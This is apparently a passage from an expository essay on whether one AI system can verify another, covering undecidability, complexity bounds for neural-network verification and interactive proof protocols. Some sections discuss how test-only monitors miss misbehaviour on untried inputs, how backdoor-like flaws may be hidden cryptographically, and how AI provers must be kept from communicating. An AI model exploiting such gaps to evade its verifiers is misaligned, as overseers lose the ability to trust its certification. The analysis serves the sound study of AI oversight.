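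Hasan encodes a system's input, its output and the policy as one string $x$, and writes $P(x)$ for the claim that the output complies. Let $T$ be a sound theory whose proofs a program can list. For all sufficiently large $n$, $T$ proves no statement of the form

$$P(x) \text{ and } K(x) > n.$$

To prove this, suppose $T$ proves such a statement. A program could search $T$'s proofs for the first proof of a statement of this form, then print the $x$ in that statement. Apart from a fixed search routine, the program needs to contain only the number $n$, which takes about $\log n$ bits. For large $n$ the whole program is shorter than $n$ bits, so $K(x)$ is less than $n$. That makes the statement false, which is impossible because $T$ is sound.

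The theorem is correct, but its proof does not depend on compliance. Gregory Chaitin showed in 1974 that $T$ cannot prove $K(x) > n$ for large $n$, so it cannot prove any conjunction that includes this claim. Hasan then infers that $T$ cannot prove $P(x)$ alone for every compliant $x$ of high complexity, which does not follow and is false for many policies. If a car's camera supplies a million random-looking bits and the policy is to stay below 30 kilometres an hour, checking compliance only requires comparing the car's speed with the limit, however complex the picture is.

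Hasan recommends that AI systems attach a proof to each output instead of relying on a verifier to recognise all acceptable behaviour. This is sensible for the same reason that Cole's factors were more useful than Lucas's verdict, but the theorem does not support it. The verifier in Hasan's model already checks proofs, so a compliant output with no proof in $T$ would have no certificate that this verifier could accept.

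### Systems that are certain to stop

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, accept Rice's theorem and conclude that builders should start from components that provably have the desired property, not from arbitrary programs. If builders combine these components only by operations that provably preserve the property, every resulting system has it. Infinitely many systems can be built this way.

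Melo and colleagues' main example is a neural network that passes its input through a fixed number of layers, so it always stops. They assume a "judge", a program that accepts or rejects each output. If inputs have a fixed length, it is decidable whether the judge accepts every output, but running the judge on the output for every possible input would take far too long. A design that needs less computation runs the judge while the network is in use and replaces each rejected output with a default that the judge accepts. This guarantees that the judge accepts every final output, but somebody still has to write a good judge, which they acknowledge is the main difficulty in practice.

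One step of a language model always finishes, but an agent that calls the model repeatedly may never stop, so Melo and colleagues suggest adding a counter that forces it to stop. They claim that guaranteed halting makes a system's other properties decidable, but this also requires a limit on the length of the input. For example, a program that takes an even number greater than 2 and tests whether it is the sum of two primes always halts, but determining whether it will ever answer "no" would settle Goldbach's conjecture.

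Defenders of the impossibility argument reply that restricting it to finite machines does not remove the undecidability. They cite a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 about first-order logic, in which statements concern "all" or "some" of the objects in a structure, such as the computers in a network. The theorem shows that no algorithm can determine, for every such statement, whether it is true in all finite structures. The proof turns any program into a statement that is true in some finite structure exactly when the program stops, because a run that stops fits in a finite table. The defenders conclude that no algorithm can certify safety across all possible finite hardware.

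But a builder has particular hardware to certify, and the question is decidable for that hardware. A guarantee for all finite hardware may also be possible, because Trakhtenbrot's theorem only rules out an algorithm that works for every statement. Many individual statements about all finite structures have easy proofs. For example, every finite group of people of different heights has a tallest member. The reply's stronger point is that checking even one finite machine can take too long, but that is a problem of computing time and would remain if nothing were undecidable.

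### Can one AI supervise another?

Proponents also extend the impossibility argument to systems that rewrite themselves. Suppose a fixed rule turns each program into its successor and makes some safe programs unsafe. Under some further conditions on the rule, no algorithm can determine for every program whether the next rewrite will preserve its safety. This is Rice's theorem applied to a property of the rewrite. Proponents conclude that only a system that has stopped changing can have a lasting safety certificate.

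One counterexample is a factoring program that adopts a new search method every day but still checks each answer by multiplication before printing it. A single proof that the printed answers are correct covers every version, even if the program learns to factor more numbers each day. In Fallenstein and Kumar's design for a self-replacing operating system, even the rule for accepting updates can change, given an assumption about large cardinals.

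Proponents extend the argument to AI systems that supervise other AI systems. They hold that any supervisor able to audit a general AI must itself be a general AI that can rewrite itself. They infer that no algorithm can certify that the supervisor will keep working correctly. Adding another system to supervise the supervisor raises the same problem, so every finite chain of supervisors ends with a system that nobody has certified.

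This conclusion does not follow from the theorem, which shows only that no algorithm is right about every self-modifying program. The chain of supervisors fails only if nobody can certify the particular system at its end, and the theorem does not imply that. The premise about generality is also mistaken, because a fixed checker such as HOL Light's kernel can check the formal proofs an AI system supplies, however general that system is. A chain of supervisors can end with such a checker, which people verify once and then leave unchanged.

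The proponents are right that stacking AI systems whose judgement nobody has verified would not produce a proof, even if every property of programs were decidable. They are also right that a verifier which only runs tests can miss misbehaviour on inputs it has not tried. This is a serious concern for neural networks, which people judge largely by testing. A verifier that can analyse the program itself is not limited to the inputs it tries, since it might find the instruction that treats other inputs differently.

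### Whether equal power matters

None of these obstacles depends on the verifier and the prover being equally powerful. Turing's argument applies to every algorithm, so a laptop with enough memory and time can decide every class of questions that a data centre can. The program being checked doesn't have to be powerful either, since the Goldbach program fits in a few lines.

This differs from incompleteness, where a system with a stronger theory can verify one with a weaker theory. To overcome undecidability in the same way, a verifier would need an oracle for the halting problem, an imaginary device that correctly determines whether any ordinary program stops. Nobody knows how to build one. Pérez-Acle repeats Turing's argument to show that even a machine with this oracle could not always decide whether other machines with the same oracle stop.

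Because of undecidability, no automatic verifier for real computers can give the right verdict on every program without ever abstaining. But an AI system verifying another has only one program to judge, and it can withhold approval if it finds no proof.

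## How much computation does it take to verify one particular system?

Verification is decidable when every program must stop within a fixed number of steps, because the verifier can run the program to the end and see what it does. Whether the verifier has enough time to do this depends on how its computing budget compares with the program's.

### Predicting an equal

Suppose a predictor $P$ takes a program's code and an input, and predicts within $T$ steps whether the program will answer yes or no. As in Turing's halting argument, one can write a program $D$ that takes a program's code, uses $P$ to predict what that program answers when given its own code, and then gives the opposite answer. $P$ is therefore wrong about what $D$ answers when given its own code. $D$ needs only the $T$ steps that $P$ takes, plus a few more to copy the code and reverse the answer. So no predictor is right about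 every program that is allowed slightly more steps than the predictor.

In 1965 Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns used this kind of argument to prove the time hierarchy theorem. In its modern form, for any reasonable time limits $T(n)$ and $T'(n)$ on inputs of length $n$:

$$\text{if } \frac{T(n)\log T(n)}{T'(n)} \to 0, \text{ some problem is solvable in time } T'(n) \text{ but not in time } T(n).$$

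The logarithm appears because the theorem needs a single contrary program that defeats every faster program. The contrary program must be able to run whichever program its input describes, so it needs a general-purpose simulator, and the best known one for Turing machines slows a program down by a factor of about $\log T$.

With a budget of roughly $T \log T$ steps, the verifier can use the same simulator to run any program that takes $T$ steps and so predict it correctly. When $T$ is a trillion, the base-2 logarithm is about 40. Equal budgets are therefore close to the borderline. A verifier with slightly less time than its peers must be wrong about some of them, but moderately more time is enough for it to be right about all of them. No amount of extra time would let a verifier solve the halting problem.

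The theorem rules out a shortcut that works for every program, but $D$ is contrived, and a verifier may have a shortcut for the particular program it has to judge. For example, a program that adds the whole numbers from one to a billion performs a billion additions, but the formula $n(n+1)/2$ gives the total at once.

Two systems of equal power cannot both predict each other by simulation, because a full simulation of one would have to include its simulation of the other, and so on without end. Critch's FairBots avoid this regress by looking for a short proof about the other program's code instead of running it.

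### One input or every input

An AI system might grant or refuse a benefit based on a form with 256 yes-or-no boxes. A second copy can check one decision by repeating the calculation with the same form and the same random choices, which takes as much computation as the original decision. If the answers match, the first copy carried out the calculation, although both copies may have applied the same mistaken rule. With some protocols, this kind of check takes far less computation than repeating the calculation, provided the first copy supplies extra evidence.

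To verify by exhaustive testing that the system never refuses an applicant who ticks box 12, a computer would have to try every way of filling in the other 255 boxes. There are about $6 \times 10^{76}$ ways, and testing them all at a billion billion forms a second would take about $2 \times 10^{51}$ years. A computer a billion times faster could cover only thirty more boxes in the same time, so exhaustive testing is almost as impractical for a verifier vastly more powerful than the system as for one of equal power.

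A verifier that can read the program may need much less computation than one that can only run it. For example, if the program's first line grants a benefit whenever box 12 on a form is ticked, the verifier can tell from that line alone that every form with box 12 ticked gets the benefit. A neural network rarely has such a line, because its behaviour depends on many numerical weights acting together.

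### How hard neural networks are to verify

Many neural networks are built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results to get a total $z$, and outputs $\max(0,z)$, which is $z$ if $z$ is positive and zero otherwise. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that it is NP-complete to determine whether any input in a given range makes such a network produce a forbidden output. This means the problem is in NP, and a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every other problem in NP.

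The proof turns a 3-SAT problem, the one about setting switches to meet a list of conditions, into a question about a network. A simple version gives the network one input $x_j$ between 0 and 1 for each switch, where 1 means on and 0 means off. For the condition "switch 1 is on, or switch 2 is off, or switch 3 is on", the network computes

$$1-\max(0,\; x_2-x_1-x_3).$$

This is 1 if the setting meets the condition and 0 if it doesn't. Setting every input to one half would also satisfy the formula, without deciding whether any switch is on. To exclude such values, the network computes one more quantity for each switch:

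$$\max(0,\; 2x_j-1)+\max(0,\; 1-2x_j).$$

This reaches 1 only if $x_j$ is exactly 0 or 1. The network's output is the sum of all these quantities. With $n$ switches and $m$ conditions, the output can reach $n+m$ if and only if some setting of the switches meets every condition. A verifier that could quickly decide, for every such network, whether the output always stays below $n+m$ could therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

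In *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2021) repaired some flaws in the original NP-completeness proof and showed that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer of ReLU units. An input that causes a forbidden output is a short certificate of a violation. The claim that a network never produces a forbidden output is a coNP claim, for which no short certificate is known in general.

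Later results concern transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, studied whether a transformer accepts any input. The question is undecidable for idealised transformers that calculate with unlimited precision. It is decidable for transformers that use fixed-width numbers, as on real hardware, but can be as hard as any problem whose solutions can be checked in exponential time. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) shows that verifying another idealised kind of transformer can require exponential memory.

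These lower bounds for transformers do not depend on any conjecture. Theorems related to the time hierarchy theorem prove that no polynomial-time algorithm solves problems this hard, even if P equals NP. But the bounds assume that inputs can be any length, and a deployed language model has a maximum input length. If that maximum is modest, a proposed violation can be checked by running the model on it once, so deciding whether there are none is in coNP again.

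### What verification tools can handle

Katz and colleagues, who proved the problem NP-complete, also built a verification tool in the same work. They tested it on 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network had 300 ReLUs and five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft. The tool proved properties over whole ranges of distances, speeds and angles, which contain infinitely many possible inputs. These networks were about ten times larger than any that earlier methods had verified.

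Such tools avoid checking most of the cases one by one. Suppose two inputs $a$ and $b$ lie between 0 and 1, and a unit computes $\max(0,\,2a-b-5)$. Since $2a-b-5$ is never greater than $-3$, the unit always outputs zero and the tool can ignore it. A unit that computes $\max(0,\,a-b)$ can output zero or a positive number, and the tool may have to consider both possibilities. With $k$ such undecided units there are up to $2^k$ combinations, but rough bounds often settle the claim for thousands of combinations at a time.

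By 2025 the best tools could verify properties of some networks with millions of parameters, or adjustable numbers. Benchmarks at the annual International Verification of Neural Networks Competition have included the small aircraft networks and VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters. For large image classifiers, the property is usually narrow, such as that small changes to a few pixels of one photograph do not change its label. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, an openly available language model from 2025, has about a trillion parameters. It would be harder to verify than its size alone suggests, because nobody can write "never gives dangerous advice" as a range of permitted outputs.

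A builder can also make a network easier to verify. In *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (2018), Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues trained networks to have many weights equal to zero, and this alone made some previously impractical verification problems practical. Training the units to stay on or off under small changes to the input made verification another 4 to 13 times faster. A system that a peer will verify could be built this way from the start, much as a supplier of proof-carrying code writes programs with the proof in mind.

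### Why the worst case does not settle ordinary cases

NP-completeness is a property of a whole class of problems. It is evidence that no single method quickly verifies every ReLU network, but one particular network may have a short proof of safety or an obvious flaw. Size alone is a poor predictor of how hard a problem is.

Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016) used a solver to settle a problem too large to solve by trying every possibility in *Solving and Verifying the Boolean Pythagorean Triples Problem via Cube-and-Conquer*. The problem was whether one can colour the whole numbers red and blue so that no three numbers with $a^2+b^2=c^2$ all have the same colour. Such a colouring exists for the numbers up to 7,824, but not for those up to 7,825. To prove that none exists up to 7,825, they wrote the requirements as a formula with more than 6,000 true-or-false variables and showed that no setting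 satisfies it. The computation took about two days on 800 processor cores and produced a certificate of about 200 terabytes, which a separate program could check.

Solvers that use the same kind of reasoning can fail on a much simpler claim, such as that 100 pigeons cannot each have their own hole when there are only 99 holes. In 1985 Armin Haken proved that resolution, the proof method underlying most of these solvers, needs exponentially long proofs for claims of this form. A person who counts the holes can see immediately that the claim is true, and stronger proof systems that can express counting have short proofs of all such claims.

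The worst case matters more when someone has a reason to make a system hard to verify. Under cryptographic assumptions, some flaws in AI models cannot be found efficiently by inspection. A verifier can still refuse to approve such a system, but it cannot take finding no flaws as evidence that there are none.

### When must good behaviour have an explanation?

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment, has tried to identify a kind of regularity that must have a checkable explanation. ARC started from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's informal principle that an outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. Neyman (2025), in *A computational no-coincidence principle*, turned this principle into a precise conjecture about circuits.

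A reversible circuit applies a series of simple logical operations that can each be undone, so different inputs always give different outputs. Let $C$ be such a circuit with $3n$ input bits and $3n$ output bits. Let $P(C)$ be the property that no input ending in $n$ zeros produces an output ending in $n$ zeros.

If a circuit has no special structure, it would be an extraordinary coincidence for $P(C)$ to be true. There are $2^{2n}$ inputs that end in $n$ zeros, and each has about a 1 in $2^n$ chance of producing an output that also ends in $n$ zeros, so we would expect about $2^n$ exceptions. With $n=10$, that is about a thousand exceptions among about a million inputs, and the chance that there are none is roughly 1 in $10^{445}$.

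Neyman conjectures that there is a polynomial-time verifier $V$, which receives a circuit $C$ and a string of advice $\pi$, such that:

- if $P(C)$ is true, some $\pi$ of polynomial length makes $V$ accept;
- for 99 percent of random reversible circuits, no $\pi$ makes $V$ accept.

The advice serves as an explanation. It need not prove $P(C)$, because $V$ may also accept some circuits that lack the property, provided they are rare among random circuits. The requirement is deliberately weaker than proof because $P(C)$ is a coNP claim, and short proofs for every circuit that has the property would be too much to expect.

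If NP equalled coNP, such proofs would exist and the conjecture would be true, since almost no random circuit has the property. Refuting the conjecture would therefore prove that NP differs from coNP, and so that P differs from NP. A quick counterexample is unlikely.

ARC is interested in neural networks, which training makes very different from random ones. If a trained network never produces a catastrophic output, although a random network of the same size would do so on many inputs, there may be a structural reason that a verifier could check. The conjecture covers only one property of reversible circuits, so it would have to be extended to apply to neural networks. It also concerns only whether the advice exists. Finding the advice could take far more computation than training the network did, unless training can produce an explanation along with the network. Since $V$ may accept a circuit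 without the property, its acceptance would not be the kind of safety certificate a gatekeeper needs.

### A conjecture that fell

Much of what computer scientists believe about how much computation verification takes rests on unproved conjectures. One of these was the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. Under ETH, there is a constant $c>0$ such that every algorithm for 3-SAT with $n$ variables takes at least about $2^{cn}$ steps in the worst case. Models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it in October 2026 with two algorithms that also count the satisfying assignments.

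According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), for $n$ variables and $m$ conditions OpenAI's algorithm takes time

$$(n+m)^{O(1)}\; 2^{O\left(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}\right)}.$$

The notation $O(\cdot)$ hides constant factors. The fraction multiplying $n$ in the exponent shrinks towards zero extremely slowly. If the hidden constant were 1, the exponent for a million variables would be about $0.97n$, compared with $0.69n$ for the method from 1985. The real constants are much worse. Szeider's threshold of $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, below which the algorithm is only an exhaustive search, applies to a refined version in the paper's appendix. The threshold for the algorithm in the main text is $2^{10^{10}}$ variables.

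The refutation has had a larger effect on theory. Researchers had used ETH to derive hundreds of lower bounds on the time needed to solve specific problems. For instance, ETH implied that no general method for finding $k$ users who are all friends with each other in a network of $n$ users could be much faster than trying every group of $k$. A stronger version of ETH, which has also been refuted, implied that finding two perpendicular vectors in a list of $n$ takes close to $n^2$ steps when each vector has enough coordinates. These conclusions may still be true, but the arguments for them no longer work.

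Neural network verification is affected in the same way. The simple translation of 3-SAT above turns a problem with $n$ switches into a network with $n$ inputs, so ETH implied that verifying ReLU networks takes time exponential in the number of inputs in the worst case. ETH no longer supports that bound, although verification is still NP-complete.

The new algorithm does not provide a fast way to verify networks either. Translating a network into 3-SAT generally requires extra variables for the steps of its arithmetic, which can cancel any gain. According to Computational Complexity, the algorithm doesn't help with the travelling salesman problem for the same reason, and the best known method for that problem still takes roughly $2^n$ steps for $n$ cities. Speeding up every NP problem this way would require an exponent for 3-SAT that grows more slowly than any fixed power of $n$, including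 $\sqrt{n}$ and $n^{0.01}$, and OpenAI's result is far from that.

People have since found simpler proofs. Cook described one by Shiva Kintali the day after OpenAI's announcement. A month later, Cook reported in *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass had written a self-contained 18-page proof. They said the main ideas were their own, and they used ChatGPT extensively to learn about the problem and test possible constructions.

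### Why anyone believes a problem is hard

Before October, the evidence for ETH and similar conjectures was largely that many able people had failed to refute them. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) reproduces an assessment written about two years earlier, which includes the example of 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero. A known method takes about $n^2$ steps for $n$ numbers. Most researchers believed that no method was substantially faster, based on failed attempts to find one and personal opinion.

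A fast algorithm for 3-SAT would yield a fast algorithm for every problem in NP, so failures on thousands of different problems also count as evidence for P ≠ NP. The corresponding group for 3SUM has only 15 to 20 problems. According to the assessment, the consequence for all of NP is more persuasive than the failed attempts, though it is not a proof.

That ranking is reasonable, but the evidence from failed attempts is weaker than it was, because people made those attempts and AI models have now found algorithms that people had missed for decades. A developer who claims that a verification problem is intractable should therefore identify the conjecture behind the claim. A new algorithm could not overturn results that follow from hierarchy theorems, such as those for transformers with inputs of unlimited length.

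### P versus NP in December 2026

AI models have also proved that some problems are hard. On 23 November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI published proofs that VP differs from VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP that Leslie Valiant proposed in the late 1970s. The conjecture concerns how many additions and multiplications it takes to calculate certain formulas from a square table of numbers. For a table with rows $(a,b)$ and $(c,d)$, the determinant is $ad-bc$ and the permanent is $ad+bc$. Larger tables have analogous formulas, in which the permanent has only plus signs. There are efficient ways to calculate the determinant of a large table, but the new proofs show that no method using a polynomial number of additions and multiplications can calculate the permanent in general.

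Aaronson reports that Anthropic's lower bound for an $n \times n$ table is $\exp(\Omega(\log^{4/3} n))$ operations, where $\Omega$ leaves a constant factor unspecified. This eventually exceeds every polynomial, but only for very large tables. If the constant were 1, the bound for a table with a thousand rows would be about half a million operations, fewer than the million entries in the table. The best known method takes about $2^n$ operations. Both proofs end with a diagonal argument, like the one used against the predictor $P$.

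A day later OpenAI released a proof that the number of steps needed to multiply two $n \times n$ matrices grows essentially like $n^{9/4}$, with matching upper and lower bounds. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, wrote that he had never expected a lower bound of this kind to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP. He now feels that a proof of P ≠ NP "is not far".

As of 5 December 2026, P versus NP remains open. In a 3 December post on Computational Complexity, Fortnow called it the biggest open problem in mathematics and said he did not expect to see a proof in his lifetime, by a person or a machine. A proof that P ≠ NP would have to show that every efficient algorithm fails, including every setting of a neural network's weights, and he sees no good approach to doing so. One reader replied that AI may soon do the equivalent of centuries of mathematical research,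 and that people once had similar reasons to doubt that anyone could rule out every arrangement of spheres in Kepler's packing problem.

Neither forecast is easy to rely on. Fortnow's argument about the lack of an approach would have applied to VP and VNP a few months earlier. But the November results concern calculations built from arithmetic operations, while a proof of P ≠ NP has to cover every kind of algorithm.

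A proof that P ≠ NP would confirm that no polynomial-time method can verify every ReLU network, which the builders of verification tools already assume. It would not make any particular network harder to verify. If P equalled NP, a network that satisfied a precise specification would have a short certificate showing this, and there would be a polynomial-time verification method, though it might still be too slow to use. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *AI's assault on the impossible*, quote the cryptographer Nicky Mouha making the same point about encryption, most of which would become breakable in theory but not necessarily in practice.

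## How can a weak verifier check claims made by a far stronger prover?

A verifier too slow to repeat a computation can often still check the result with a random test. Suppose a data centre multiplies two matrices $A$ and $B$, each with 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, and returns the product $C$. The schoolbook method takes a trillion multiplications. In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds noticed that a verifier can choose a random column $r$ of zeros and ones and test whether $A(Br)=Cr$, which takes about 300 million multiplications. If any entry of $C$ is wrong, the test fails with probability at least one half, so the chance that twenty tests with new random columns all miss the error is at most one in a million. The data centre would have to know the columns in advance to prepare a false $C$ that reliably passes.

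Interaction lets a verifier check things it could not work out alone. For example, a colour-blind verifier has two balls that look identical to it, and a prover claims that their colours differ. The verifier hides the balls, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether they have changed places. If the colours are the same, the prover can only guess, and has about a one-in-a-million chance of being right twenty times in a row.

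The verifier's random choices matter as much as its conversation with the prover. If its questions followed a fixed rule, the prover could predict them all and write out the whole conversation beforehand. That text would be an ordinary certificate, so the method would work only for NP claims.

Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff defined interactive proofs in the mid-1980s. MIT's lecture notes *SumCheck* (2026) give the usual definition, in which the verifier runs in polynomial time and uses random coin tosses. An honest prover gets the verifier to accept a true claim with probability at least 2/3, and no prover, however powerful, gets it to accept a false one with probability above 1/3. The two fractions are arbitrary, because repeating the protocol and taking the majority verdict makes both error probabilities as small as desired.

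### Sumcheck on three switches

In 1989 Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan found a protocol, now called sumcheck, for proving the sum of a polynomial's values over exponentially many inputs. It also works when there are only a few inputs.

Take three switches and two conditions: "switch 1 or switch 2 is on" and "switch 1 or switch 3 is on". The prover claims that exactly five of the eight settings meet both conditions. To turn this into a sum, write 1 for on and 0 for off, and let

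$$f(x_1,x_2,x_3)=(x_1+x_2-x_1x_2)(x_1+x_3-x_1x_3).$$

The first bracket is 1 if switch 1 or switch 2 is on and 0 otherwise, and the second does the same for switches 1 and 3. So $f$ is 1 on the settings that meet both conditions and 0 on the rest, and its sum over the eight settings is the count.

All the arithmetic is modulo 13, so 13 and its multiples count as zero and every result is a whole number from 0 to 12. These numbers form a field, meaning we can add, subtract, multiply and divide them. The polynomial also has values at inputs that are not switch settings, such as $x_1=3$, and the verifier asks about those.

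An honest run goes as follows.

1. The prover adds up $f$ over all settings of $x_2$ and $x_3$, leaves $x_1$ as a variable $x$, and sends the result, $g_1(x)=x^2+2x+1$. The verifier checks that the degree is at most 2 and that $g_1(0)+g_1(1)=1+4=5$. It then picks a random number, 3, and sends it. It computes $g_1(3)=16$, which is 3 modulo 13.
2. The prover now has to show that $f$ with $x_1=3$ adds up to 3 over the settings of the other two switches. It sends $g_2(x)=5x+12$. The verifier checks that the degree is at most 1 and that $g_2(0)+g_2(1)=12+17=29$, which is 3. It sends the random number 7 and computes $g_2(7)=47$, which is 8.
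3. The prover sends $g_3(x)=f(3,7,x)=9x+6$. The verifier checks the degree again and finds that $g_3(0)+g_3(1)=6+15=21$, which is 8. It picks the random number 5 and computes $g_3(5)=51$, which is 12.
4. The verifier works out $f(3,7,5)$ for itself. It gets $(-11)\times(-7)=77$, which is 12. The two values match, so it accepts.

Now suppose the prover claims a total of 6. It cannot send the true $g_1$, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 5, so it has to send a different polynomial. Two different polynomials of degree 2 or less agree at no more than two points, and a clever cheating prover will choose one that agrees with $g_1$ at two.

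1. The prover sends $2x^2+8x+11$. Its values at 0 and 1 are 11 and 21, which add up to 6 modulo 13, so the check passes. This polynomial agrees with $g_1$ only at 2 and 5. If the verifier happened to pick either number, the remaining claim would be true and the cheater could finish honestly. The verifier picks 3 and gets 1, where the true value is 3.
2. The cheater must now defend the false total 1. It sends $9x+9$, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 27, which is 1. This agrees with the true polynomial only at 4. The verifier picks 7 and gets 7, where the true value is 8.
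3. The cheater sends $7x$, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 7. This agrees with the true polynomial only at 10. The verifier picks 5 and gets 35, which is 9.
4. The verifier computes $f(3,7,5)=12$. Since 12 is not 9, it rejects.

The cheater's chance of escaping detection was 2 in 13 in the first round and 1 in 13 in each of the others. Over the whole run it was $1-\frac{11}{13}\cdot\frac{12}{13}\cdot\frac{12}{13}$, or about 28 percent, and no other strategy does better. In general, if $f$ has $m$ variables and degree at most $d$ in each, a cheater escapes with probability at most $d/|F|$ per round and $md/|F|$ overall, where $|F|$ is the number of elements in the field. Practical systems use much larger fields. With $2^{124}$ elements, the same cheater would succeed about twice in $10^{37}$ attempts.

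Eight settings are few enough to check directly. With 300 switches there are too many settings to try, but the verifier needs only 300 rounds and one evaluation of $f$, which takes a few multiplications per condition. A laptop could do the verifier's work in under a second. The prover can also use the protocol to prove the coNP claim that no setting meets all the conditions, by showing that the total is zero.

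### IP = PSPACE

Adi Shamir soon extended the method to every claim in PSPACE, including who wins the game in which players take turns naming places. The first player can force a win if there is a move such that, for every reply, there is a further move, and so on. Arithmetic can express both "for every" and "there is". If $a$ and $b$ are 1 for true and 0 for false, then $ab$ is 1 when both are true, and $1-(1-a)(1-b)$ is 1 when at least one is true. Each such product can double the degree of the polynomial, so after a hundred turns the prover's messages would be far too long to send. Shamir found a way to keep the degree low, so a prover can convince the verifier, without writing out a strategy, that the first player can force a win.

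PSPACE is also the limit for a single prover. A machine with polynomial memory can work out, very slowly, a prover's best strategy and how often it would succeed. So the class of claims with interactive proofs, IP, is exactly PSPACE.

The theorem does not give the verifier a certificate it can pass on. Someone reading a sumcheck transcript cannot tell whether the numbers 3, 7 and 5 were random or the prover knew them beforehand.

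### More than one prover

A verifier can check much more by questioning two provers separately, as detectives do with suspects, because it is harder to keep a false story consistent when neither knows what the other was asked. The provers have unlimited time and may agree on any plan in advance, but they cannot communicate once the questions begin. László Babai, Fortnow and Lund proved in 1990 that two such provers can convince a polynomial-time verifier of every true claim in NEXP, the class of claims whose certificates may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. This result is written MIP = NEXP.

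One such claim is that a transformer with fixed-width numbers accepts some input, where the input may be of any length. The provers could convince the verifier of this even if the shortest accepted input were too long for the verifier to read. The theorem is not known to cover the opposite claim, that the transformer accepts no input, which a safety check would usually need to verify. The theorem also does not apply if the provers can exchange messages. Two copies of an AI model can serve as the provers even if they think alike, but someone has to keep them from communicating.

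Provers who cannot coordinate their answers behave like a fixed written table of answers, and this idea led to the PCP (probabilistically checkable proofs) theorem of 1992. Ordinary evidence is hard to spot-check because an error may be in only one place. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, use the example of a conference schedule. If the schedule must meet 500 requirements and breaks one, checking a single requirement at random has a 1 in 500 chance of finding the conflict. Under the PCP theorem, the certificate for any NP claim can be rewritten in a polynomially longer form, in which any attempted proof of a false claim has errors almost everywhere. The verifier reads a fixed number of bits at random positions, however long the proof is, and catches a false claim with probability at least one half.

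The theorem doesn't make certificates easier to find, since the prover has to start from an ordinary one. It also requires the proof to be fixed before the verifier chooses where to look, because otherwise the prover could adapt its answers to the queries.

The furthest extension uses two provers who share entangled quantum particles. The provers still cannot send each other messages, but by measuring the particles they can get results more closely correlated than any plan made in advance would allow. Zhengfeng Ji, Anand Natarajan, Thomas Vidick, John Wright and Henry Yuen proved in 2020 that such provers can convince an ordinary polynomial-time verifier that a program halts. The verifier's time depends on the length of the program, not on how long it runs. If the program never halts, the verifier accepts with probability at most one half, which repetition can reduce. The result is written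 MIP* = RE, where RE is the class of claims that a search will eventually confirm if they are true.

The provers can show that a program halts, but the theorem gives no way to show that a program never halts, so it does not solve the halting problem. "This program never opens the safe" is a claim of the second kind. There is also no computable limit on how many entangled particles the honest provers might need for a program of a given length. If there were, an algorithm could decide the halting problem by searching through all strategies up to that size.

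### Why an equal may be unable to prove a true claim

In all these theorems, soundness holds against provers with unlimited time. But completeness assumes that the honest prover also has unlimited time, which is not true when the prover and verifier are two systems of equal power.

In the sumcheck protocol for 300 switches, the obvious way to compute the honest prover's first message is to add up about $10^{90}$ values. A peer might know a short argument that no setting meets all the conditions, but that would not be enough to answer the verifier. The verifier's questions concern inputs such as $x_1=3$, and an argument about switches that are only on or off need not cover those inputs. Shamir's protocol also requires a huge amount of work from the prover, even when the computation being proved is quick. According to MIT, proving the result of a computation that uses $S$ bits of memory takes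 the prover at least $2^{S\log S}$ steps, which is roughly $2^{10{,}000}$ for 1,000 bits.

So the classical results let a laptop check a prover with unlimited power but do not show how one laptop could convince another.

### Proofs that cost little more than the computation

Goldwasser, Yael Tauman Kalai and Guy Rothblum (GKR) fixed this in 2008 for computations that a machine can carry out in practice. Their protocols are doubly efficient, meaning that the honest prover does little more work than the computation itself requires and the verifier does far less.

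"Delegating Computation: Interactive Proofs for Muggles" treats the computation as a circuit of additions and multiplications, arranged in layers that each take their inputs from the one before. The prover states the output. That value is a sum over the gates of the previous layer, so the verifier can use the sumcheck protocol to reduce the prover's claim to one about a random combination of that layer's values. Another sumcheck reduces this to a claim about the layer before, and so on until the claim is about the input, which the verifier can check directly.

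For a circuit with $S$ gates in $D$ layers and an input of length $n$, the costs are:

- about $D$ rounds, times some power of $\log S$, with about as much communication;
- about $n+D$ steps for the verifier, where $D$ is again multiplied by a power of $\log S$;
- polynomially many steps in $S$ for the prover, which later protocols reduced to a constant multiple of $S$.

For a trillion gates arranged in 100 layers of ten billion, this comes to about 6,600 short rounds. The wiring must follow a regular pattern so that the verifier can use a short description of it. The saving shrinks as the computation becomes more sequential, and disappears when each step depends on the one before. In 2016 Omer Reingold, Guy Rothblum and Ron Rothblum gave a different protocol that handles long computations if they use little memory.

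A system that has run a computation can therefore prove the result to a peer, and checking the proof takes the peer much less work than rerunning the computation. This works for claims that a particular computation gave a particular output. It does not help a prover show that a neural network never gives a forbidden output, unless the prover already has a feasible computation that establishes this.

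### Soundness that rests on cryptography

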